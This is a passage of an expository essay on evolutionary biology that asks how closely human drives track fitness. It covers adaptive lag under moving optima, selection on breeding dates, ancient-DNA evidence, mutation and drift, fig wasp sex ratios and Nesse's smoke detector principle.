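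### Wanting grandchildren

People can learn about reproduction in ways that great tits cannot. A forager can watch dozens of families, ask her elders about earlier ones, plan years ahead, and count grandchildren without knowing anything about genes. According to an opposing argument, people would therefore have left more descendants if they had wanted as many grandchildren as possible. Instead, comfort, curiosity and status occupy much of their effort, and few people find a hundred grandchildren more appealing than two. The argument is most convincing for people today, but it may also apply to foragers who could plan.

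The economic models lend this some support, because they imply that a wish for descendants is useful alongside other drives, but they count against a wish for grandchildren that replaced those drives. Rayo and Robson mention evidence that people like the smell of potential mates whose immune systems are compatible with theirs. This compatibility matters for their children's health, but no forager could have worked that out. Similarly, if custom recommended a slightly poisonous root to pregnant women, a woman who cared only about grandchildren would eat it, while one who found the taste disgusting might refuse. The number of grandchildren is also only a proxy for fitness, since it leaves out a sister's children and whether the grandchildren will themselves reproduce.

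The usual explanation for why people lack a strong wish of this kind is that the ability to plan evolved late. Robson notes that the brain's reward centres are ancient, whereas the frontal lobes, which support deliberate decisions, expanded much more recently. Our ancestors felt hunger and lust long before they could think about grandchildren. People may also have taken a long time to understand fatherhood, and until they did, a man could not know which children were his son's.

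The late arrival of the ability to plan for grandchildren explains why the older drives exist, but it explains less well why a wish for grandchildren did not grow stronger beside them. Modern humans have existed for at least 150,000 years, or about 6,000 generations of 25 years. In the simple model of selection, a trait with a 1% advantage spreads in about 1,400 generations. If foragers could plan for grandchildren during even a quarter of those 150,000 years, a stronger wish for them had time to become common. Its weakness today suggests either that no suitable mutation arose or that foragers with a stronger wish did not consistently leave more descendants.

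## How far selection ran behind a changing environment

Even if selection could have produced the best drive for an environment, the environment may have changed first, leaving an adaptive lag. Farming and contraception are familiar causes of lag, but climate, prey, diseases and social life had been changing for two million years before farming began. How much fitness our ancestors lost to lag depends on how fast the best setting for each drive changed and whether it kept changing in the same direction.

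### A steadily moving optimum

Suppose the climate slowly gets colder, so that the best strength of appetite rises a little each generation. People with stronger appetites leave more children, who inherit part of that extra appetite, so the average appetite rises too. At first it rises more slowly than the best value, and the gap between them widens. But selection gets stronger as the gap grows, so eventually the average rises as fast as the best value and stays a constant distance behind it.

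Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, review this "moving-optimum" model. With the bell-shaped fitness curve used earlier, selection moves the average each generation by

*G* × lag / (ω² + *P*)

where *P* is the trait's variance in the population, *G* is the part of that variance that children inherit, and ω² sets the width of the curve. If the best value moves by *k* each generation, the gap stops growing once the average also moves by *k*, so

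lag = *k*(ω² + *P*) / *G*

Setting *P* to 1 expresses the lag in standard deviations. If *G* is 0.3 and ω² is 20, the lag is 70 times *k*. The lag multiplies average fitness by exp(−lag² / 2(ω² + *P*)).

| Movement of the best value per generation (*k*) | Time to move one standard deviation, with 25-year generations | Lag, in standard deviations | Fitness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25,000 years | 0.07 | 0.01% |
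| 0.01 | 2,500 years | 0.7 | 1% |
| 0.03 | about 830 years | 2.1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 250 years | 7 | 69% |

Few populations could survive the fastest of these rates for long. A human population keeps its size if women raise two children each on average. For women to still average two after a 69% loss from lag, they would have to average more than six without it. Kopp and Matuszewski conclude that populations can rarely sustain genetic change faster than about 0.1 standard deviations per generation.

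This limit applies only when the lag reduces the total number of surviving offspring. If a man with too weak a desire for status has fewer children and his rivals have that many more, the population can survive a large lag.

The results also depend on the width of the fitness curve. *Increase in body size is correlated to warmer winters* gives 11 as the average of published estimates of ω². At that value, the fastest rate in the table would reduce fitness by 49% rather than 69%. Weaker selection makes the loss larger, because a population has to fall further behind before selection is strong enough for it to keep pace with the environment.

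A moving optimum can also increase genetic variance, because rare variants become useful and spread. Kopp and Matuszewski cite simulations in which the variance rose as much as fourfold in large populations. With four times as much genetic variance, a *k* of 0.1 would produce a lag of about 1.8 standard deviations and a loss of 7%. But the increase takes time and hardly occurs in populations with an effective size of a few hundred.

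### Sudden shifts and fluctuations

If the best value shifts once and then stays there, the gap shrinks by one seventieth each generation under the same assumptions. It halves in about 48 generations, or 1,200 years. A shift of two standard deviations would reduce fitness by 9% at first and by a little over 2% after those 48 generations.

When the best value fluctuates around a fixed average, the responses to selection don't accumulate as they do under a steady trend. Suppose the best value is two standard deviations above the average in one generation and two below it in the next. Selection moves the population up by about 0.03 standard deviations, then back down. The population stays near the middle and loses about 9% of its fitness each generation. Under rapid fluctuations, the loss depends on how far the best value swings, whereas under a steady trend it depends on how fast the best value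 moves.

Stroud, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection maintains distinct species phenotypes in an ecological community*, found that selection fluctuated among wild lizards. Stroud told Georgia Tech that selection often reversed direction from one year to the next, and that the species stayed much the same because the reversals cancelled out. Selection that directly favoured a species' average features was extremely rare.

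Populations can follow slower fluctuations more easily because, when several generations in a row face similar conditions, the response to selection in one generation still helps the next. Animals that can adjust within a lifetime also lose less fitness, provided they have a reliable cue to current conditions.

### Breeding dates in birds and mammals

The best evidence on moving optima in the wild concerns when animals breed. De Villemereuil, Charmantier and colleagues (2020), in *Fluctuating optimum and temporally variable selection on breeding date*, combined 39 datasets on 13 bird and 8 mammal species, each covering between 9 and 63 years. The datasets recorded each animal's breeding date and its reproductive success that year. They fitted a fitness curve to each dataset, letting the best date vary from year to year, and compared this with models in which the best date never moved, in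 which earlier or later was always better, or in which the date made no difference.

The data favoured models in which selection varied between years, but only modestly favoured models with a best breeding date over those without one. Where there was good evidence of a best date, its standard deviation between years was 1.9 times the spread of breeding dates within a year for birds and 3.1 times for mammals. De Villemereuil and colleagues estimate that these fluctuations reduced average fitness by 18% in birds and 33% in mammals. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the range for birds runs from almost nothing to more than 60%.

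Birds also bred late on average. Their best date was about 3.7 standard deviations earlier than their actual average, with a range from 0.7 to 7.5. Combining this gap with the average width of the birds' fitness curves gives a fitness loss of roughly 16%. The gap for mammals was 1.75 standard deviations, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Individual birds partly followed shifts in the best breeding date. Among those that bred in consecutive years, changes in breeding date had a correlation of about 0.25 with changes in the best date. This reduced the differences in selection between years, but the birds still bred later than the best date. The mammals showed no clear overall correlation, although American red squirrels seemed to follow the best date fairly well.

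A gap of this size could be adaptive lag. At the Hoge Veluwe in the Netherlands, warming has moved the peak in caterpillar numbers earlier, and *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope* reports that the resulting mismatch has strengthened selection for earlier laying in great tits. But this warming is recent and human-caused, so the finding is weak evidence of how far behind great tits were before it began.

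Birds may also breed late for reasons other than lag. Well-fed birds tend to breed earlier and also to raise more young, which can make early breeding look more useful than it is. Breeding early may also reduce a mother's chance of surviving to breed again, an effect that most annual counts would miss. One older theory predicts that birds should, on average, breed later than the best date. Hadfield and Reed (2022), in *Directional selection and the evolution of breeding date in birds, revisited*, show that this prediction fails if the relationship between nutrition and breeding date can evolve.

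A population can also stay away from its optimum without evolving toward it. *Can threatened species adapt in a restored habitat?* estimates that the best laying date for the hihi, a threatened New Zealand bird, is around 5 October. The most common date is 1 November, about one standard deviation later, and the paper predicts no evolutionary response.

Breeding date may be an especially hard trait to get right, because a bird must choose a date before it knows when food will peak. Human drives operate over much longer periods. A forager lives through many good and bad years, so some of the yearly variation averages out within a lifetime.

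### Inherited differences in fitness

A study of one trait can miss a lag in others. In *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022) instead measured inherited differences in overall fitness. Using records of 249,430 birds and mammals from 19 wild populations, they counted each animal's lifetime offspring, including zero for the many that died young. They tested whether relatives had more similar totals than unrelated animals, after allowing for influences such as a shared mother, year of birth and inbreeding.

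The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher showed that selection by itself raises average fitness each generation by the inherited variance in relative fitness, so a variance of 0.10 means a 10% increase. Bonnet and colleagues found a median variance of 0.10 and an average of 0.185, about twice the average in earlier studies. The evidence for inherited variance was clear in roughly half the populations. Genes accounted for only about 3% of the total variation in fitness, and most of the rest presumably came from environment and luck.

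A population growing by an extra 10% every generation would soon be enormous. None of the 19 populations grew this way, so something must have cancelled the gains. Bonnet and colleagues suggest harmful mutations, immigrants with less suitable genes, and changes in the environment, of which only the last is adaptive lag.

These results show that selection could still have improved the populations, but they don't show how far the populations were from the optimum. In the moving-optimum model, a trait contributes *G* × (lag / (ω² + *P*))² to the inherited variance in fitness. With the values used above, a trait with a lag of 0.7 standard deviations contributes 0.0003, so a population would need 300 such traits to reach the median of 0.10. Together, those lags would reduce its fitness to 3% of the maximum. Three traits with lags of 7 standard deviations would produce the same variance and the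 same loss of fitness.

That is hard to believe of populations that were maintaining themselves. Either fitness curves are often much narrower than the model assumes, or much of the inherited variance comes from something else, such as harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed.

The results also vary a lot between species. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, studied about 6,000 common terns over 28 years and estimated that the inherited variance in lifetime fitness was effectively zero, though with great uncertainty. McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014), in *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, found very little such variance in a population of red squirrels. A population may have low variance because it is close to an optimum, or because it lacks the genetic variants that would take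 it closer.

Bonnet and colleagues' average suggests that selection can work quickly. At that average, a trait with a heritability of 0.3 could change by up to 0.24 standard deviations per generation, though observed traits rarely change by more than 0.03.

### Climate swings in the Pleistocene

During most of human evolution, ice sheets grew and shrank in cycles that at first lasted about 41,000 years and later about 100,000. The palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed in the 1990s that this instability shaped human ancestors more than any single habitat. A genetic variant that helped only on dry grassland would lose its advantage when the forest returned. Over many such changes, selection would favour variants that helped people cope with new conditions, an idea Potts called variability selection.

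If Potts is right, drives should depend heavily on current conditions and on learning, which would limit lag. Laland and Brown agree that variable environments selected for adaptability, but think people created much of the variability themselves. The hypothesis is hard to test because a match in timing between climate swings and new tools or larger brains does not show that one caused the other. It also gives no estimate of how much fitness people lost during each change.

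The moving-optimum model can give a rough idea. Suppose the best strength of a drive swings smoothly between two standard deviations above its average and two below, and that the drive can't adjust within a lifetime. With the same values as before, the losses are:

| Length of one full cycle | Greatest lag, in standard deviations | Average fitness lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 0.2 | 0.1% |
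| 41,000 years | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 years | 1.5 | 3% |
| 1,000 years | 2.0 | 5% |

The great ice-age cycles were slow enough for selection to follow. Shorter swings would have left drives more poorly matched to the environment. Greenland ice cores record some large temperature changes within decades, though people in Africa would have experienced them differently.

### Milk and other recent changes

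Milk digestion is the standard example of selection catching up with a new way of life. Many adults feel ill after drinking milk because they no longer make enough lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar. Genetic variants that keep the enzyme active are common in populations with a long history of dairying. Laland and Brown cite a comparison of cultures by Holden and Mace, which found that dairying spread before the variants did. Selection therefore lagged behind the change in diet, but it reduced the lag within the last ten thousand years.

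Selection has had less effect on lactose tolerance where people rarely drank milk. Bourrat and Griffiths point out that people of Han Chinese ancestry may develop more problems with lactose either because milk becomes more common where they live or because they move to places where it is already an important food.

Researchers can now use ancient DNA to look for such changes across the whole genome. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. They tested whether each variant had become steadily more or less common, beyond what shared ancestry and migration could explain. They found 479 places in the genome, including the lactase gene, where the probability of selection was above 99%. The largest earlier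 count in a single study was 21.

The typical variant among the 479 had an advantage or disadvantage of about 0.86% per generation. In the simple model of selection, a variant with this advantage takes about 800 generations, or 20,000 years, to go from 0.1% of the population's gene copies to half. A drive that needed one rare variant could therefore lag behind a changing environment much longer than a drive that selection could adjust through many common variants.

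Selection on some variants also reversed direction. A variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. Akbari and colleagues suggest that this happened because the diseases people faced had changed.

### Bodies and drives in the ancient-DNA record

Most of the clear evidence of selection concerns the body, especially its defences against disease. Selected genetic variants accounted for 5.7 times as much of the inherited variation in blood, immune and inflammatory traits as comparable variants chosen at random. The ratio was 1.2 for behavioural traits and 1.0 for mental, psychiatric and nervous traits. Neither ratio differed clearly from 1, the value expected if selection had not concentrated on those traits.

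Selection could still have changed behaviour. When many variants affect a trait, selection can change it by making each variant only slightly more or less common. Akbari and colleagues added up many small effects and found that genetic scores for body fat and schizophrenia had fallen over the last ten thousand years, while scores for cognitive performance had risen. But those scores come from studies of people in industrial societies, and it is unclear how the same variants affected early farmers. The scores also didn't measure parental love or the desire for status as foragers would have felt them.

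Body fat comes closest to a drive, since appetite affects it. Its score fell by about one standard deviation in ten thousand years, or 0.0025 per generation. In the moving-optimum model, a response this slow implies an average lag of less than 0.2 standard deviations and a fitness loss of under 0.1%. One explanation for the decline is that storing fat helped foragers survive shortages but became harmful once people produced their own food. Signs of poor nutrition in the skeletons of early farmers fit this explanation less easily. The variants may also have acted through metabolism rather than hunger.

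There is much less evidence about foragers. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune, heart and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before, perhaps because of new diets, larger populations and closer contact with animals. This is consistent with less change in foraging times, at least for those traits. But their samples cover less than 1% of the last two million years. David Reich, who helped lead the study, told The Debrief that the most important period of human evolution was one to two million years ago, and suggested that ancient DNA may not reach back that far.

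### Which drives could have lagged before farming

A steady trend in the environment probably reduced foragers' fitness only slightly. Two million years is about 80,000 generations. If the best strength of a drive had shifted by just 0.01 standard deviations per generation, it would have shifted by 800 standard deviations in total, far too much for us to still call it the same drive. Long-run trends must therefore have been much slower or have stopped for long periods. Kopp and Matuszewski report that the fossil record fits this pattern, with long periods of little change and occasional bursts. Where a trend did last, the loss of fitness from one drive was probably well below 1%.

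Larger losses were possible for a while after a sudden change, such as a move to a new habitat. They would have been smallest for drives that respond to the body's state, such as thirst and hunger, which can become stronger in any climate when water or food runs short. Sexual desire and parental love also dealt with problems that every generation faced, although the best amount of care for each child may have changed with food supplies and with how long children depended on adults. Fixed tastes and fears could lag further behind. A group that moved away from dangerous snakes might have kept its fear of them for thousands of years, but an unnecessary fear of something rare does little harm.

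The wish for status is the drive that could most easily have lagged behind its best strength for a long time. That strength depended on how hard other people competed, what weapons they had, whom they could recruit as allies and what high rank brought. All of these could change within a few generations, and each person's response changed the conditions for everyone else. Evolving opponents can keep an optimum changing even in a stable climate, as cuckoos do for the birds that raise their chicks. The population could also survive a large lag in this drive. A loss of several per cent could therefore have persisted, but only if the best strength changed faster than selection and learning could follow, and nobody has measured how fast it changed.

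## What genes and development kept selection from building

A drive can fall short of the best feasible design even in an environment that never changes. Selection needs suitable variants to act on, and mutation and chance continually undo some of the adaptation it produces. Orzack and Sober call optimality models "censored" because they leave out these influences.

### Missing variants and shared genes

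A variant that would improve a drive may never arise. A particular change to one letter of human DNA occurs in roughly one gene copy in 100 million each generation. A common estimate of our ancestors' effective population size is 10,000, or 20,000 gene copies, so that change would arise about once in 5,000 generations. Even a helpful variant usually disappears by chance while it is rare. One with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of spreading, so the average wait for one that spreads would be 250,000 generations, or more than six million years.

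Many genes affect the strength of an existing drive, so selection can usually adjust it without waiting for one particular mutation. A new kind of drive, such as a wish for as many grandchildren as possible, may have needed several rare changes.

Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects more than one trait, creates a different problem. Suppose foragers did best when they were aggressive toward prey but mild with neighbours, and the best levels of the two kinds of aggression were two standard deviations apart. If the same genes set both in exactly the same way, the population would settle halfway between those levels. Each trait would be one standard deviation from its best level, and under the fitness curve used earlier, the two errors together would reduce fitness by about 5%.

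Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, usually delays a better design rather than ruling it out, because two traits rarely share all their genetic influences. If the genetic correlation between them were 0.9, selection could eventually bring both to their best values, but it would have only a tenth as much inherited variation for separating them as it would if they were uncorrelated. Getting halfway to the best separation would take about 480 generations, or 12,000 years, instead of 48.

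Development can rule out a design more firmly, because each new form has to grow through a modified version of an old process. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres leave from behind the retina. Turning the vertebrate retina around would require many changes to how the eye grows, and the intermediate forms would probably see worse. The blind spot does little harm, however, since each eye covers the other's.

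### Harmful mutations and chance

New mutations damage working genes in every generation. Selection removes harmful mutations, and one that does twice the harm lasts about half as long. The average loss of fitness therefore depends mainly on how often harmful mutations arise, not on how bad each one is. If 1,000 genes contribute to a drive, and each of a gene's two copies has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful mutation per generation, the loss is about 1,000 × 2 / 100,000, or 2%. This loss would persist however long the environment stayed the same.

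Chance also moves a trait's average, because some parents have more children than others for reasons unrelated to their genes. This random change, or genetic drift, adds a variance of about *G*/*N*ₑ to the average each generation, where *G* is the inherited variance and *N*ₑ the effective population size. Selection meanwhile pulls the average back by a fraction *G*/(ω² + *P*) of its distance from the best value. When the two balance, *G* cancels out, and the average wanders around the best value with a variance of

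(ω² + *P*) / 2*N*ₑ

With ω² at 20 and *P* at 1, as before, the results are:

| Effective population size | Typical distance from the best value, in standard deviations | Average fitness lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 1.25% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.025% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.0025% |

Genetic drift reduces mean fitness by about 1/(4*N*ₑ) per trait, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size. The width of the fitness curve doesn't change this loss, because a trait under weaker selection drifts further from its optimum but loses less fitness for a given deviation. Even a hundred independent traits would together lose only about 0.25% in an effective population of 10,000. Drift could cause large losses only in very small populations, so it is a poor explanation for a human drive that tracked fitness badly.

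### Why fig wasps should have few sons

To measure the effects of the other limits, researchers need a behaviour whose best value they can calculate. The sex ratio of pollinating fig wasps (the proportion of sons among a mother's offspring) comes unusually close to meeting this requirement. Herre, Jandér and Machado (2008) note that researchers can often count all of a single mother's sons and daughters.

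Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) describe the life cycle in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*. One or a few mated females squeeze into a fig through a tiny opening, often losing their wings on the way. They lay one egg in each of many small flowers inside. The sons emerge first, mate with the females in the same fig and chew a way out. In most species the sons never leave the fig, but the daughters fly off to find other figs.

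When a fig wasp is the only mother in a fig, her sons compete only with one another, so she needs just enough of them to mate with her daughters and open the fig. When two mothers share a fig, a son can also mate with the other mother's daughters, so sons become more valuable.

Suppose each of two mothers lays 100 eggs, and one of them lays 25 sons and 75 daughters. Counting a daughter and a son's mate as equally good sources of grandchildren, the other mother would do as follows:

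| Her sons | Her daughters | Mates her sons win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 28 | 123 |
| 15 | 85 | 60 | 145 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 35 | 65 | 82 | 147 |
| 50 | 50 | 83 | 133 |

Her best reply is also 25 sons, so neither mother can gain by changing. With *n* mothers, the same reasoning gives a proportion of sons equal to (*n* − 1)/2*n*.

Inbreeding lowers this figure slightly. As in ants, sons develop from unfertilised eggs, so when brothers and sisters often mate, mothers become more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons. If every fig has *n* mothers with equal numbers of eggs, the correction is (4*n* − 2)/(4*n* − 1), and the best proportion of sons becomes

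(*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1) / [*n*(4*n* − 1)]

The best proportion of sons, which Hamilton called "unbeatable", is 3/14 (21%) for two mothers and 10/33 (30%) for three, and it approaches one half as the number of mothers grows. The formula gives zero for a lone mother because it does not account for the few sons needed for mating. Lone mothers in 39 species averaged about 12% sons.

Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that selection for a rough bias toward daughters is very strong. In a population where others lay equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother who lays 10% sons has 80% higher fitness. Selection is much weaker near the best ratio. A mother who shares a fig and lays 210 eggs should have 45 sons, but any number from 42 to 48 gives her at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. Fig wasp populations are so large that selection could in principle remove even smaller errors, if conditions stayed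 constant.

### How closely the wasps fit

In 1987, the biologist Edward Allen Herre compared thirteen species of fig wasp and found that sex ratios came closer to the predictions in situations the wasps met more often (reported in Greeff and Newman, 2010, *Testing models of facultative sex ratio adjustment in the pollinating fig wasp*). Pentz (2020) adds that species whose mothers usually lay alone adjust their ratios less when a second mother is present. The species that commonly meet both situations adjust most.

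How strongly selection adapts a trait to a situation depends on how often the situation occurs and how much it affects fitness. If drives work the same way, hunger should have guided foragers better in an ordinary dry season than in a rare famine, unless the famine was exceptionally deadly.

Herre's conclusion depends on knowing which mothers laid the eggs. Researchers usually counted the dead mothers in a fig and assumed that each had contributed equally. Molbo, Machado and colleagues (2003), in *Cryptic species of fig-pollinating wasps*, tested that assumption with genetic markers in 46 figs with more than one dead mother. Only ten figs contained offspring from more than one mother, and in five of those the mothers belonged to different species that look alike. Counting only the mothers who had contributed made the observed ratios fit the theory significantly better, and Molbo and colleagues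 concluded that the theory was even more accurate than biologists had thought.

Greeff and Kjellberg rate the predictions less highly. They assembled 36 data sets on 25 species, and in nearly all of them the proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers, as predicted. But the proportion was lower than predicted in 16 of 24 species when two mothers shared a fig, and in 17 of 20 when three did. The average error was small for two mothers, at 1.5 percentage points, and rose to 4.3 points for three. No species fitted both the predicted ratios and the assumptions behind them.

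Some of this error may arise because researchers count adult wasps, whereas the theory is about the sex ratio of eggs, and many larvae die. In one species, 23% of male larvae died but fewer than 7% of females, which would make a clutch with the best sex ratio appear to have too few sons. In another, more females than males died. Until researchers know which pattern is common, the errors are not a reliable measure of lost fitness.

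### Sons first, daughters later

A simple laying rule can explain much of the apparent adjustment. Suppose a mother lays 20 sons and then up to 180 daughters. If she is alone and lays all her eggs, 10% of her offspring are sons. If other mothers take so many flowers that she can lay only 100 eggs, she still has 20 sons but only 80 daughters, so 20% are sons. That is close to the best proportion for two mothers, and she reaches it without counting the other mothers.

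Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, tested for such a rule in five species in southern China. They killed some mothers with ether an hour after they entered a fig and let others finish laying. Between 66% and 70% of the offspring from the first hour were male, compared with 14% to 21% over a full laying period. In one species they put up to 70 mothers into a single fig, and the proportion of sons rose to about 70%, although the theory never predicts more than half. Greeff and Kjellberg accept that this reveals the mechanism, but point out that selection could not have adapted wasps to crowding they never encounter.

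In about half the species studied, mothers lay sons first and also lay more of them when they share a fig. Greeff and Newman worked out the parents of 2,489 wasps from 28 figs, each shared by two mothers. Each mother adjusted to both her own number of eggs and the other's. A model in which mothers used both numbers explained the data 36 times better than one in which they used only their own. Mothers with many eggs still laid too few sons, and the median loss was about 1% of fitness.

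Although the rule of laying mostly sons first is simple, selection may have maintained it and tuned how many sons come first. Greeff and Kjellberg note that wasps in three genera follow it, although their last common ancestor lived more than 70 million years ago. Under this rule, a mother who arrives late or has few eggs automatically has a higher proportion of sons, which is usually what she should have, but no fixed number of early sons can be best in every fig.

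It is unclear whether a lack of inherited variation keeps fig wasps from producing better sex ratios. According to Greeff and Kjellberg, no study has measured how much of the variation in these ratios is heritable.

### The wrong neighbour

*Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes* (Greeff, Mnguni and Warren, 2025) describes a case where the rule fails in ordinary conditions. *Ceratosolen arabicus* pollinates the sycamore fig in South Africa's Kruger National Park and often shares figs with two other species, *Ceratosolen galili* and *Sycophaga sycomori*. Males of those species do not compete with *C. arabicus* males for mates, so a mother who is the only *C. arabicus* female laying in a fig should have few sons whether or not the other species are there.

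The researchers let a *C. arabicus* mother enter a fig alone or about half an hour after a mother of one of the other species. They counted the offspring in 20 figs and measured fitness by the number of daughters.

| Other mother in the fig | Proportion of sons | Fitness lost to fewer offspring | Fitness lost to the wrong sex ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | – |
| *S. sycomori* | 16% | 19% | 5% |
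| *C. galili* | 25% | 27% | 12% |

Competition for flowers reduced the number of daughters in both cases. When sharing a fig with *C. galili*, mothers also laid extra sons, as if they were sharing with their own species. The two species separated about 40 million years ago, and they must still recognise their own species when they mate. Mothers may fail to recognise it when laying because much of their antennae breaks off as they enter the fig.

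This shortfall was measured in natural conditions, but the estimate comes from few figs and assumes that lone mothers behave optimally. Greeff and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a simple inherited mechanism that cannot respond differently to the two kinds of neighbour. They argue that weak selection cannot explain it, because *C. arabicus* shares 15.5% of its figs with *C. galili* and the two have lived together for at least 750 generations.

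That argument is weaker than it looks, because a 12% loss in 15.5% of figs averages just under 2% across all figs. In a simple model of selection, a rare variant with a 2% advantage takes about 700 generations to replace its rivals, so 750 generations would barely be enough. But the two species have probably lived together for much longer, which makes a constraint more plausible.

Laying extra sons whenever another wasp is present may also be adaptive, as the best rule for an animal that cannot tell the species apart. Almost half of the *C. arabicus* mothers in the park shared their figs only with others of their own species. The constraint would then be the inability to tell species apart, and the response would be a reasonable compromise.

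Greeff and colleagues use the same problem to question part of the evidence linking precision to frequency. One species that seemed to adjust its sex ratios well turned out to be two, so some mothers may have been responding to females of the other species.

### Behaviour that carries over

An animal may also behave in a way that harms its fitness in one setting because the same tendency helps it in another. Female fishing spiders sometimes kill courting males before mating with them. In 1997, the biologists Göran Arnqvist and Stefan Henriksson proposed that this aggression carries over from hunting. A young female who readily attacks prey eats more, grows larger and later lays more eggs. If the same genes govern her behaviour towards prey and males, selection for aggressive young hunters could produce adults who attack potential mates.

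The adaptive explanation for females killing males before mating is that a male is a useful meal and other males will come. Suppose a female has a 30% chance of killing each suitor. If only one male ever arrives, she has a 30% chance of dying unmated, but if five arrive, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. She may also be rejecting poor mates. Fewer attacks when males are scarce would support this explanation. If females were equally fierce towards prey and males in all conditions, that would suggest instead that the aggression carries over from hunting. Both explanations could be true, since aggression carried over from hunting might do little harm where males are common.

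Selection on one sex can also change behaviour in the other, because males and females share most of their genes. Male zebra finches that mate outside their pair can have extra young, but what females gain is less clear. Wolfgang Forstmeier and colleagues reported in 2011 that the tendency was partly heritable in captive finches, and that much the same genes seemed to affect it in both sexes. Selection on males could then have produced the behaviour in females as a by-product. If a variant gave males 3% more young and females 2% fewer, it would still spread, because it would raise the average across the sexes by 0.5%.

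On the adaptive view, a female who mates outside her pair gains better genes for her young or protection against an infertile partner. The by-product explanation also became less convincing in 2020, when a larger analysis by several of the same researchers found little support for the genetic link between the sexes and more support for genes that affect several traits within females. Even if the link exists, it may not last, because selection can favour variants that act in only one sex.

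### From egg-laying to mammalian motives

Mammals' drives also depend on old mechanisms with several uses. The hormone oxytocin, for example, helps with birth and milk release and contributes to a mother's attachment to her young. A mutation that improved one of these effects might harm another. A motive could therefore cause regular losses in one situation, like the wasps' response to a neighbour, because selection could not change it there without making it worse in a more common situation.

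The size of the wasps' losses can't be generalized to mammals. A fig wasp lays all her eggs in a short time and rarely gets a second chance, whereas many mammals can correct an early mistake. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb soon after birth and drives other lambs away. Humans can learn over years which relatives repay help or which neighbours are dangerous. Such learning could make a crude inherited motive work much better than its genetic design alone would suggest.

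Population size has the opposite effect. *C. arabicus* numbers in the millions, so selection can favour very small improvements that chance would often have overridden in our ancestors' smaller populations. The theory also gives an exact best number of sons, but no comparable formula exists for how much a forager should have loved a third child or wanted to outrank a cousin.

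## Acting on uncertain cues

A fig wasp that lays extra sons beside a female of another species makes a mistake, but laying extra sons beside any other female may still be the best rule for a wasp that cannot tell the species apart. Hunger, fear, lust and parental love also depend on cues that sometimes mislead. These drives can track fitness well despite frequent mistakes, because fitness depends on how much harm the mistakes do, not on how many there are.

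### When to run from a noise

Suppose an impala hears a rustle and must either flee or stay. Fleeing from nothing is a false alarm, which costs *F*. Staying when a lion is there is a miss, which costs *M* more than fleeing would have. If the chance of a lion is *p*, the average cost of wrongly fleeing is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the average cost of wrongly staying is *pM*. The impala should therefore flee when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

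*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If failing to flee from a lion does 99 times as much harm as fleeing from a harmless noise, the threshold for fleeing is a 1% chance of a lion. Out of 100 noises that each carry that chance, about 99 are harmless, and fleeing from all 99 does as much harm as failing to flee from one lion.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares this to a household smoke alarm that often goes off when someone burns the toast. In his example, fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal uses the 100 calories even when the lion is real, so failing to flee from a real lion leaves it 9,900 calories worse off than fleeing, and the threshold is again 1%. For noises right at the threshold, 99% of flights are false alarms. Nesse applies this figure to all of the animal's flights, but the overall share is lower because the impala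 also flees from louder noises, which more often come from lions.

An earlier paper, Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, gives a fuller calculation. An attack costs 1,000 times as much as a flight, predators make 10% of the noises, and their noises are louder on average. If the average loudness of the two kinds of noise differs by two standard deviations, 89% of the best-designed animal's flights are false alarms. If it differs by four, so that the noises are easier to tell apart, 65% are. The same assumptions imply these costs per noise, counting one flight as 1:

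| Rule | Wrong decisions (two standard deviations) | Average cost | Wrong decisions (four standard deviations) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flee only if a predator is more likely than not | 7% | 54 | 1% | 7.4 |
| Flee whenever the chance exceeds the threshold | 82% | 0.96 | 19% | 0.36 |
| Know for certain | 0% | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 |

The rule that makes the fewest mistakes leads to by far the greatest loss. With the poorer cue, the best rule is wrong four times out of five. Its loss is only slightly below the loss of 1 from running at every noise, and almost ten times what it would be with certain knowledge. No other rule could do better with the same ears, so the impala does as well as its hearing allows, though not as well as we can imagine.

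Nesse applies the same reasoning to cough, vomiting, pain and anxiety, which do little harm compared with what they prevent. He also expects animals to adjust their thresholds, since each narrow escape suggests that predators are common nearby. But he could find no measurements of how well real cues separate danger from noise for any bodily defence, so his calculations show only that a nervous animal may be well designed.

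### Men's estimates of women's interest

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extend this reasoning to human judgement. They argue that when one mistake regularly harmed fitness more than the other, selection favoured judgements biased toward the less harmful mistake. An ancestral man who wrongly thought a woman wanted him lost some time and effort, whereas one who failed to notice her interest lost a chance to have a child. They therefore expect men to overestimate women's sexual interest. A woman who trusted a man who then left could end up raising a child alone, so they expect women to underestimate men's commitment.

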